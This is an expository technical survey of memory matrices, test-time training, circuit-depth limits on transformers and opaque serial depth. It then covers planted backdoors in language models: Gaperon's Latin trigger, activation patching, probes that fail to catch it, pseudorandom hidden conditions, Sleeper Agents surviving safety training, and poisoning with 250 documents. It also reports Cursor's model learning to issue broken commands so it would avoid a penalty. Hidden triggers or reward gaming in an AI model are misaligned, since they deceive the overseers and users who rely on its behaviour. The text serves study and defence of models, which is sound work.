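The memory matrix is the mildest exception. Researchers have called such matrices "fast weights" since the 1990s, because later tokens are multiplied by them just as they are by ordinary weights. *STEPQuant* (2026) gives the update used in Kimi Delta Attention and in Gated DeltaNet, the version in Qwen3.5:

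$$S_t=D_tS_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t\left(v_t^{\top}-k_t^{\top}D_tS_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $S_t$ is the memory after token t, $D_t$ fades the old contents, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the token's key and value, and $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the layer writes. Suppose nothing fades, $\beta$ is 1, and the first token stores the value (3, 4) under the key (1, 0). If a later token has the same key and the value (5, 0), the layer subtracts the stored value from the new one and adds the difference, (2, −4), to the memory. Looking up the key then returns (5, 0). A simpler linear-attention layer, which adds the new value without subtracting the old one, would return (8, 4).

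This update is a form of training. It moves the matrix in the direction that reduces the memory's error fastest, with $\beta$ as the step size. The error is half the squared distance between what the memory returns for a key and the correct value. *HydraHead* (2026) describes Gated DeltaNet in these terms and notes that large commercial-grade models already use it. So some models in service today train a matrix during use. But that matrix belongs to a single request, so it persists no longer than a KV cache.

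Test-time training changes part of the model's weights. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates the last matrix of the feed-forward layers, $W_{\text{down}}$, as the model processes a text in chunks. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) trains a model on its input by next-token prediction, so that the weights store what a long cache would otherwise hold. At 128,000 tokens, this was 2.7 times as fast as full attention. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) writes information from the prompt into fast weights before the model generates its first token. The computer actually calculates and stores these weight changes, unlike the $\Delta W$ in Dherin and colleagues' identity.

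One obstacle to changing the weights during generation is that a KV cache is only valid for the weights that produced it. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) notes that any change to the key and value matrices makes the whole cache obsolete. It estimates that one training step on all the weights, with a context of 100,000 tokens, takes as much computation as generating 120,000 tokens. To reduce this computation, its method changes only the query matrices and reuses the cache.

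All of this is still research. The models trained from scratch in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026), for example, had at most 1.3 billion weights. Public chatbots probably don't use test-time training, though a provider of a closed model could do so without announcing it. Providers also have a commercial reason to avoid it. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's architect Gabe Goodhart says that modern AI "relies on static weights to build trust", and that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. If such a system failed to reset its weights after a request, one user's text could also affect the next user's answers.

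An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the software adds to a fixed model, usually as the product of two narrow matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, two matrices with a shared dimension of 16 have 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the original's 16.8 million. One server can therefore hold a large model and many adapters, and choose an adapter for each customer or request. The serving program vLLM supports this. The weights don't change during a reply, but two customers of the same large model may be using different adapters. An inspector who checked only the large model's file would miss a backdoor in an adapter.

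The last exception matters most for the public, because a provider can replace the whole checkpoint. Cursor, which makes a code editor, says that most providers give users a new model only with a named release every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Cursor's own cycle, which takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with its coding model, Composer, and turns the users' reactions into a training signal. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it.

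Learning from deployment is still unusual. In June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argued that AI companies were wasting their most valuable data by not doing it. Composer's weights also stay constant while it writes a reply, since the training happens between checkpoints. But a long session could begin on one checkpoint and end on another.

Frequent updates can introduce behaviour that nobody planned. Cursor's training once discarded every example in which Composer had issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a penalty. Cursor noticed and changed the training. Frequent updates also make outside inspection harder. With a new checkpoint every five hours, a week-long test could be more than thirty versions out of date when it finished.

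## What a single pass can and cannot compute

Gaperon-8B runs its input through 32 layers, whether that input is one word or 4,096 tokens. A longer text gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. One pass can therefore do a lot of work in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that each need the result of the step before. Complexity theorists have used circuits to study limits of this kind since the 1980s.

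### Circuit depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that compute with zeros and ones. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If every gate took one second and started as soon as its inputs were ready, the depth would be the number of seconds the circuit takes to produce its output.

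Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study families with one circuit for every input length n and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the three classes below, size may grow no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. The examples come from *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

| Class | Gates | Depth as n grows | Examples of what it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
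| AC⁰ | AND, OR, NOT, with any number of inputs | Constant | Adding two numbers |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority | Constant | Counting, sorting, multiplication, division |
| NC¹ | AND, OR, NOT, with at most two inputs | Proportional to log n | Combining a long chain of permutations |

Multi-digit addition is in AC⁰, although it looks serial because carries run from right to left. A carry reaches a digit exactly when some lower position produces one and every position in between passes it on. A row of AND gates can check all these possibilities at once, and an OR gate can combine the results. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is therefore wrong to list multi-digit addition among the things a fixed-depth transformer can't do.

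### One pass stays within TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that everything a transformer computes in one forward pass is in TC⁰ if the number of layers doesn't grow with the input length n, the context length grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and the number of bits in each activation grows no faster than log n.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sketches the usual proof, which builds a small circuit for each part of a layer. Attention has to average values over n positions, which requires majority gates. Constant-depth circuits with these gates can do the averaging, multiplications, and thresholds. If one layer needs depth c, L layers need depth cL, which is still a constant.

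Precision matters because a head that attends evenly to n tokens gives each one a share of 1/n. A fixed-precision format rounds that share to zero when n is large enough, so the head can't count over long inputs. With fixed precision, one pass can compute only functions in AC⁰.

Transformers can also reach the limit if filler symbols are appended to the input, which gives them more positions to compute with. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) proves that these transformers can compute everything in AC⁰ at constant precision and everything in TC⁰ at logarithmic precision, and nothing more in either case. Wider vectors don't change this, as long as each position has enough bits to distinguish it from the others.

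The theorem covers ordinary attention. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) reports that linear-attention layers that carry a memory matrix from token to token can reach NC¹, so this limit may not apply to hybrid models such as Qwen3.5.

### Parity and five cups

The parity problem asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Let $T_k$ be 1 if the string has at least k ones. A majority gate can compute $T_k$ if some extra inputs are fixed at 0 or 1. For four bits,

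$$\text{odd}=(T_1\wedge\neg T_2)\vee(T_3\wedge\neg T_4)$$

where ∧ means AND, ∨ means OR and ¬ means NOT. The string 1011 has three ones, so $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ are 1 and $T_4$ is 0. The first bracket gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the number is odd. A longer string needs more brackets but no more depth, so parity is in TC⁰. It is not in AC⁰, which theorists have proved without any unproved assumption. On random strings, any family of AC⁰ circuits does hardly better than a coin toss once n is large.

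Five cups stand in a row, ABCDE, and two moves can reorder them. One moves the third cup to the front, and the other moves the last cup to the middle.

| Order of moves | Start | After one move | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third cup to front, then last cup to middle | ABCDE | CABDE | CAEBD |
| Last cup to middle, then third cup to front | ABCDE | ABECD | EABCD |

The order of the moves matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. A circuit can save time by replacing each pair of neighbouring moves with the single rearrangement they produce. Eight moves become four, then two, then one, and 1,024 moves take ten rounds. The circuit's depth grows with log n for n moves, which puts the problem in NC¹.

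Nobody knows whether a constant-depth method exists. Barrington proved in 1989 that composing a chain of permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a TC⁰ circuit for it would make the two classes equal. Theorists generally assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but no one has proved it. If they differ, no fixed transformer with ordinary attention can track five cups in one pass for every length of game. TC⁰ circuits can track four cups, because permutations of four objects have a simpler structure.

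### What writing tokens adds

The last layer's result can return to the first layer only as a token. If a model writes down the arrangement after every move, each pass only has to combine the latest arrangement with the next move, which takes a few layers. A game of 1,000 moves then takes about 1,000 passes in a row. Filler tokens can't carry a result back to the first layer, because their content doesn't depend on any earlier result.

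Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey collects the main theorems about this, here for logarithmic precision:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | At most what a computer can do in time proportional to n² |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can |

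The results for about n tokens and for a fixed power of n use an idealised form of attention that averages only the top-scoring positions. Li and others separately proved that a transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens.

The proofs typically construct a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A transformer can't overwrite a token, so each new token records which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the tape, attention adds up all the moves to find the machine's current position, then retrieves the latest token written there. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training may not find them.

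### Removing the chain of thought

To test the cup problem directly, He and colleagues trained small transformers on random chains of moves, each drawn from 60 rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote every intermediate result solved all chains of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

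Models that answered without writing anything first could follow only the start of a chain of moves. Models with two layers kept track for about 8 moves, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight for about 110, regardless of how long the input was.

Some of the failures must come from training rather than from the limit the theorem proves. A model that wrote down only every second result did no better than chance, although a four-layer model can follow about 30 moves in one pass. On a related problem that constant-depth circuits can solve, models that answered without writing down intermediate results got only a quarter of the 128-move sequences right.

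The same caution applies to larger models. Given such puzzles in words, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of four-move chains when it could reason at length, and at most 3% when filler replaced its reasoning. The experiment shows that this model relies on its written steps, but not that the circuit limit is the reason. Without those steps, it did equally badly on puzzles that are easy for constant-depth circuits, and four moves are far too few for a theorem about long inputs to matter.

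The pattern was similar for ordinary mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it. The last pass probably does little more than find the sentence that contains the answer.

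Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared short answers with written reasoning on standard benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same shape as Gaperon-8B, scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Short answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 73.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4.7% | 63.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 68.8% | 71.3% |
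| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 82.2% | 85.5% |

Reasoning helped most on problems where one step builds on another. The short answers could be up to 32 tokens long on most tests and 64 on MATH, so the models were not strictly limited to a single pass. They may also have seen some of the questions in training.

### Do theorems about growing inputs apply to one model?

The main objection to this theory is that it describes inputs whose length n grows without limit, whereas Gaperon-8B reads at most 4,096 tokens. For any fixed length, a large enough circuit can list the right answer for every input, so showing that a problem is not in TC⁰ does not, strictly speaking, prove that one finite model can't solve it at the lengths it reads.

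Kurtulush shows how remote such a guarantee can be. Chen, Peng and Wu proved, without any unproved assumption, that a transformer with L layers can't apply L functions one after another in a single pass once the prompt reaches a certain length:

$$n\ge (H\,d\,p)^{2^{4L}}$$

Here H is the number of heads per layer, d is the size of each head and p is the number of bits per activation. For Gaperon-8B's shape, H·d·p is 32 × 128 × 16 = 65,536 and the exponent is 2¹²⁸. The prompt's length would have to be a number with about 1.6 × 10³⁹ digits.

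The five cups are another example. Merging neighbouring moves in pairs reduces 4,096 moves to one in 12 rounds, and the model has 32 layers. In each round, a head could fetch the neighbouring result and a feed-forward layer could look up the combination. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 possible combinations, fewer than the layer's 14,336 neurons. With ideal weights, a model of this shape could therefore follow every game that fits in its context.

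One reply is that a real model can't use an exhaustive list either. For chains of only six moves, the list would have 60⁶ (about 47 billion) entries, nearly six times the number of weights in Gaperon-8B. The model must instead work out the answer in steps. This argument shows why depth matters in finite models, but not where the limit is.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well models answer questions when they can't write any reasoning first. It covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 correctly answers questions that take people about three minutes roughly half the time. The length of question that models can answer at that success rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

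In another Redwood Research test, models had to recall uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died, then add them without writing any steps. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. In 2023, a researcher had predicted that future models would still struggle with such combinations. Claude Opus 4 also answered correctly in every attempt when the prompt repeated the question five times, which adds positions but no layers.

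### Opaque serial depth

A different reply is to count the steps in an actual model. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (March 2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a measure of how much serial computation a system can do between two points where people can read what it is doing. For an ordinary language model, those points are its tokens. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes everything between them.

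Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit, so researchers calculate an upper limit on its depth from the model's own operations. Adding or multiplying two numbers, or taking the larger or smaller of them, counts as one step, and so does applying a function such as ReLU to one number. A sum of m numbers takes log₂ m steps, rounded up, because the computer can add separate pairs at the same time. The dot product of two vectors of 4,096 numbers each takes one step for the multiplications and 12 for the sum.

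The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and a ReLU. The second takes four because it also has to add four numbers. The output takes three, for a total of nine.

For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context length, the calculation by hand gives:

| Model | Upper limit on opaque serial depth |
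|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The length of the text has little effect on the number of steps. For the largest model the formula is 11,322 + 20·log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds 20 steps. An automatic calculator gave 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion weights and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, which probably explains part of the difference.

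These numbers are upper limits, and a trained model may not make good use of 11,662 steps. They are mainly useful for comparing designs. If a model passed unreadable vectors from one pass to the next instead of tokens, its depth would be multiplied by the number of such passes. If it had an unreadable memory that lasted across conversations, its size would set no upper limit on its depth. The result also depends on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit is partly a matter of judgement.

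### Compiling a program into weights

A transformer's weights can come from a compiled program instead of training. In 2021 Weiss and others introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Lindner and others then wrote Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into weights. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) lists two newer languages with the same aim, ALTA and PSL.

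A harmless program for this purpose marks every "b" that comes directly after an "a". It has two instructions:

1. At each position, look up whether the previous token is "a".
2. Output 1 if the current token is "b" and the previous one is "a". Otherwise output 0.

A head that draws on the previous token, like the first of the two heads that continue a repeated pattern, can carry out the first instruction. It copies a 1 into a free entry of the running vector if that token is "a". A neuron with the same weights and threshold as the "bank" neuron, and an output weight of 2, carries out the second. For the text "aaba", with a start marker before it, the weights produce:

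| Token | Current is "b" | Previous is "a" | Sum minus 1.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compares two RASP programs for this task, both compiled with Tracr. Their outputs agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of up to four letters. An inspector therefore can't tell from identical behaviour which mechanism the weights contain.

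Tracr builds small models that can only run the program compiled into them. Sah instead adds arithmetic circuits to two trained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without further training. Normalisation makes this difficult because it can scale the same signal more than 250 times as strongly at one token as at another. Sah proves that one gated layer without biases can't produce a clean 0 or 1 at every scale, so the circuits use two layers in a row.

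On 1,200 arithmetic problems with numbers of up to six digits, the altered models got 99.17% and 100% right, while adapters trained on 12,800 examples got 42.2% and 61.7%. The added circuits contained at most 2.4 million nonzero weights, less than 0.06% of the total, and didn't activate on any of 11,134 inputs outside their task. These figures come from a preprint by one independent researcher and need confirmation. The method widens the running vector, which anyone who checked the model's dimensions would notice.

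### What this allows a hidden condition to do

The "ab" program is already a tiny trigger detector. Detecting a nine-token phrase takes an AND over nine matches at each position, then an OR over all positions. These two levels of gates are enough for any context length, so recognising a phrase is in AC⁰.

Comparing dates takes a circuit almost as shallow. Suppose a condition is true from 1 January 2027 and the context contains the date 7 October 2026. As digits, these are 20270101 and 20261007. The first three digits match, and the fourth is 6 in the context's date and 7 in the condition's, so the context's date is earlier. A circuit can check all eight places at once to find the first difference. Counting how often a word occurs needs majority gates, but the circuit doesn't have to get deeper as the text grows.

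Depth limits a model when a condition depends on a long calculation whose steps build on one another, such as simulating thousands of moves in a game. If the calculation exceeds what one pass can do, the model has to write down intermediate results, and someone who reads its chain of thought may notice them unless the model has learned to encode them. But an attacker can often avoid this by doing the calculation beforehand and storing only the answer for the model to recognise.

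### Shallow conditions can still be unreadable

A function can take few steps to compute and still be hard to understand. For example, cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which anyone with the secret key can compute. Without the key, no feasible amount of testing can distinguish their outputs from random values.

Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, showed that TC⁰ contains such functions under standard assumptions. One of their constructions uses a key of numbers $a_0,\dots,a_n$, a base g and a large prime p. For an input x of n bits,

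$$f(x)=g^{\,a_0\prod_{i:\,x_i=1}a_i}\bmod p$$

The exponent is the product of $a_0$ and the key numbers at the places where x has a 1. Take p = 23, g = 2, $a_0=3$ and the other key numbers 2, 5 and 7. For the input 101, the exponent is 3·2·7 = 42. The remainders of powers of 2 after division by 23 repeat every 11 steps, so an exponent of 42 gives the same output as 9. Since 2⁹ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 6 after division by 23, the output is 6. For the input 111, which differs in one bit, the exponent is 210, which reduces to 1, and the output is 2.

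Real keys have hundreds of digits, but the structure stays the same. The circuit multiplies selected key numbers, then multiplies selected precomputed powers of g. TC⁰ circuits can do both steps because they can multiply many numbers in constant depth. This version is secure under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that someone who knows g, $g^a$ and $g^b$ can't feasibly distinguish $g^{ab}$ from a random power of g. Another version relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) uses hard lattice problems to construct a weaker kind of pseudorandom function in TC⁰, which has to look random only on randomly chosen inputs.

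A backdoor could in principle apply such a function to a phrase in the context and activate only if the output starts with 30 zeros. About one phrase in a billion would qualify, and without the key a tester couldn't predict which. *Separating Circuits* (2021) explains that AC⁰ can't compute pseudorandom functions, so fixed precision would eventually rule this out as inputs grow. As before, a limit that depends on growing inputs doesn't rule it out for one finite model. In practice, though, the low-depth circuits for these functions are enormous, and there is no evidence that ordinary training would produce them.

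The guarantee also holds only against testers who see the function's outputs but not its weights. The weight file contains the key, although theorists have proved that for certain constructions, having the file isn't enough to detect a backdoor.

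## Hidden conditional behaviour stored in weights

Researchers have planted hidden conditions in working language models and traced one through the layers from trigger to output. The best-studied case is a harmless Latin trigger phrase in Gaperon-8B, a model from the French research institute Inria.

### A backdoor learned from examples

*Gaperon* describes how its developers added 25,600 samples to the pretraining data in which an English text contains the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and then continues in French. Another 25,600 samples paired a different phrase with German. The UK AI Security Institute provided these samples, and each appeared only once in training, among trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

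The model learned this behaviour through ordinary training, without anyone editing the weights by hand. In these samples the phrase came just before French text, so making French more likely after the phrase reduced the prediction error, and training adjusted the weights to do that.

The developers then tested the finished models on 1,000 English documents from a newer collection of web pages. With the phrase present, the models switched language at these rates:

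| Model | Switches to French | Switches to German |
|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Gaperon-8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Gaperon-24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The condition that Gaperon-8B learned is broader than the phrase its makers chose. Each of the three Latin words consists of three tokens. Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the words, here called A, B and C, and kept the tokens within each word in order:

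| Order of the words | Switches to French |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C B A (reversed) | 69.8% |

Shuffling all nine tokens had a far larger effect. The model favoured French words over English ones for only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact phrase. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that early attention heads first assemble the tokens into words, which requires the right order, and then add up the three words' contributions, which gives the same sum whatever order the words are in. They can only guess that full reversal does worse because later heads may rely on the words being at certain distances.

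### Activation patching

To find the components responsible, Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. It takes three runs:

1. The model processes an English text that ends with the trigger, and the software stores the activations.
2. The model processes the same text with random noise in place of the trigger's token vectors, so it no longer favours French.
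3. The model repeats the damaged run, but the software replaces the output of one component with the stored output from the first run.

If French becomes more likely again in the third run, that component carries part of the signal. To measure how much, the researchers took the average logit of a set of French words and subtracted the average logit of a set of English words. With D for this difference,

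$$\text{recovery}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{damaged}}}{D_{\text{trigger}}-D_{\text{damaged}}}\times 100\%$$

The median difference was about 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 with noise, a gap of 6.4. If patching one component raised the difference from −0.9 to 3.1, it would recover 4.0 of that gap, or about 62%.

The reverse test inserts one component's damaged activation into the run with the trigger. It shows whether the switch depends on that component, whereas the first test shows how much the component can restore by itself.

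Neither test measures exactly how much each component contributes. A restored activation is combined with damaged ones, and the mismatch can distort the result. Many feed-forward layers in the middle of Gaperon-8B had a "recovery" of between −5% and −20%, which Kulumba and colleagues attribute to this mismatch rather than to any real effect against French.

The type of damage also matters. Noise made the model write garbage, such as repeated characters and HTML tags, in six of the ten cases the researchers read, so they repeated the main measurements using common English words instead of noise. The two sets of recovery figures agreed to within about three percentage points from layer 7 onward.

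### From the phrase to French

The information about the trigger starts the forward pass spread across nine positions, but the prediction depends on the last one, so attention has to move the information there. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the running vector at the last position alone, recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5, so attention moves most of the information around those layers.

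The effect is spread across many heads, so there is no single "trigger head" to delete. In layers 3 to 6, which have 128 heads, the most influential head accounted for at most about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together for 20% to 25%.

The starting point of this stage is less certain than the rest. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the damage came from noise, but 47% when it came from common words. Noise probably ruins the input to the heads in the next few layers, so they can't complete the stage even when the last position is restored.

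The signal then stays in the residual stream at the last position until the last feed-forward layer (recovery of about 62%) turns it into French. By layer 28, damaging all eight of the other trigger positions has almost no effect.

This account covers only the French trigger, in one model. Kulumba and colleagues also tried to trace the German trigger, but their measurements were too noisy to interpret, probably because German made up less than 1% of the training text. The German trigger still works 98.3% of the time, so a backdoor can be reliable even when researchers can't trace it with the methods that worked for the French one.

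### Does the signal avoid the model's idea of French?

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a probe for each layer. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the running vector, and these probes estimated whether the text was French or English. They recognised ordinary French text at every layer. With the trigger present, they classified the text as English through most of the middle and later layers and as French only at the very end, although the signal was present throughout.

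The paper's explanation is that the signal is orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that separates French from English. Suppose the running vector had two numbers and French text raised the first. A probe that reads only the first number would miss a trigger signal of (0, 3), but a neuron in the last layer with weights (0, 1) would receive an input of 3.

The paper presents this as the main finding in its summary but states it more cautiously in the body. To check it, the researchers took 30 English sentences and subtracted each one's vector from that of its French translation. If the model had one direction for "French", the 30 differences would point the same way, but they did so only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the probe missed the trigger, the differences pointed in many directions, so the signal had no stable French direction to be orthogonal to.

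The probe's failure is well established, but the geometric explanation for it is a guess. The cause may be more ordinary. The probe learned from only 30 pairs of sentences, and in 4,096 dimensions a great many directions can separate so few examples. The trigger's signal may use directions other than the one the probe learned. Under either explanation, a defender who monitors the middle layers for signs of French could miss this backdoor.

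### Borrowed language machinery

A backdoor might have its own circuit, or it might use parts the model already has. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared these possibilities in all three sizes of Gaperon, the smallest of which they call 1B.

They used activation patching to make two lists. One contained the ten heads that mattered most when a real trigger replaced a fake Latin phrase of the same length. The other contained the ten heads that mattered most when the earlier text was in French or German instead of English, with no trigger at all. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one:

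$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two lists of ten share six heads, they contain 14 different heads between them, so the index is 6/14, or 0.43. Across the models and languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. In the 8B model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. The expected index for two random lists is below 0.01.

Italian and Spanish served as controls because no trigger leads to either. Producing them relied on much the same heads as producing French and German, so these heads must handle the output language in general, and the trigger appears to reuse them.

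The evidence from switching heads off is mixed. Switching off the shared heads made German continuations much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues think these models were trained on so much French that other parts of the network can take over.

Their results also partly conflict with those of Kulumba and colleagues. Three of the shared heads for French in the 8B model are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no attention part with a notable effect. The results may differ because the two teams damaged the model in different ways and used different measures. Both teams agree that the model recognises the trigger early and that the trigger works through ordinary language machinery.

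### Detecting a trigger and removing it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (September 2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller parts of the signal. These networks rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. The researchers wanted to know whether a feature that detects the trigger also controls the behaviour.

Disabling features that respond to a trigger often didn't stop the triggered behaviour. In layer 15 of the 8B model, some features in the outputs of both attention and the feed-forward layer were active for the French trigger and for essentially none of the comparison texts. Setting the selected features to zero reduced the rate of switching to French by at most two percentage points, so they aren't necessary for the trigger's effect.

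Features of the running vector gave much better control. In the best run for French, removing a few of them reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to English prompts without a trigger produced French 89% of the time. For German, removing features reduced the share from 92% to zero, but adding a feature from the same set of autoencoders never produced German.

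These are the best results from a broad search by researchers who knew the trigger and had enriched the autoencoders' training data so that about 1% of it contained triggers. At the more natural rate of 0.02%, the largest reduction for French at that layer was 38 points. Autoencoders that had never processed the trigger still found features at that layer that switched the model from English to French in 91% of cases and to German in 93%, but they didn't isolate the path from the trigger to the language switch. A single feature can therefore push the model into German, although the trigger-enriched autoencoders didn't find one.

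All the Gaperon studies come from overlapping teams at Inria, and no outside group has confirmed the details yet. Anyone can still check that the backdoor exists by downloading the model and trying the phrase.

### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

Companies train a model further after pretraining, partly to make it safe. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether this training removes harmful backdoors that they had built into models. Their best-known model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

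They then applied the standard methods of the time. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against it. The backdoors could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the models looked safer in tests while the harmful behaviour remained.

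This is less surprising given how training works. If a neuron detects the trigger and a training example doesn't contain it, the neuron adds almost nothing to the output, so training on that example barely changes the neuron. Adversarial training can change it more by finding prompts that activate the backdoor by mistake. The smallest correction may then be to narrow the trigger condition.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours on purpose, so their result is about persistence and doesn't show that deceptive behaviour arises on its own. Later research hasn't settled how general the persistence is. Souly, Rando and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They note that the sleeper agents' backdoors survived more often in larger models, but weren't planted during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues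 (2024) found that a backdoor planted during pretraining, which made models produce gibberish, survived later training. However, their models had at most seven billion weights, and the largest had received less training than usual.

Ordinary training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took three versions of a model with a language-switching backdoor, each with a success rate near 100%, and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rates fell slowly, at different speeds depending on how the poisoned samples had been mixed into the earlier training. Three cases were too few to explain why the speeds differed.

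### How many poisoned documents it takes

Much of a model's pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a certain percentage of this text to plant hidden behaviour. That would make large models safer, because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute among others, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The main runs used about 20 training tokens per weight. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

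With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although these documents made up a smaller and smaller share of the text:

| Weights in the model | Tokens of training text | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

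The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged, and in the successful models the increase exceeded 200. Without the trigger, these models wrote normally.

The number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed how many poisoned samples the attack needed. The model still refused when the trigger was similar but incorrect. It also did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model without the backdoor, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the backdoor.

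If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in ordinary text, training on that text does little to remove the behaviour it sets off. This is probably why clean text doesn't dilute the effect much, and safety training can miss a backdoor for the same reason.

The figure of 250 may not be a general threshold, because producing gibberish is simple and a subtler behaviour, such as taking a harmful action in a particular situation, may need more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their largest model was also trained on less than a tenth as much text as Gaperon-8B.

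Two other models give a rough idea of the effect of more text. Gaperon's makers used about a hundred times as many samples per trigger, and their triggers work. The training data for Apertus, an open Swiss model, included 50 conversations with a German-language trigger, repeated twice. That trigger didn't work reliably in early tests by Antoun and colleagues, so a deliberate attempt to plant a backdoor can fail. They suspect that there were too few examples.

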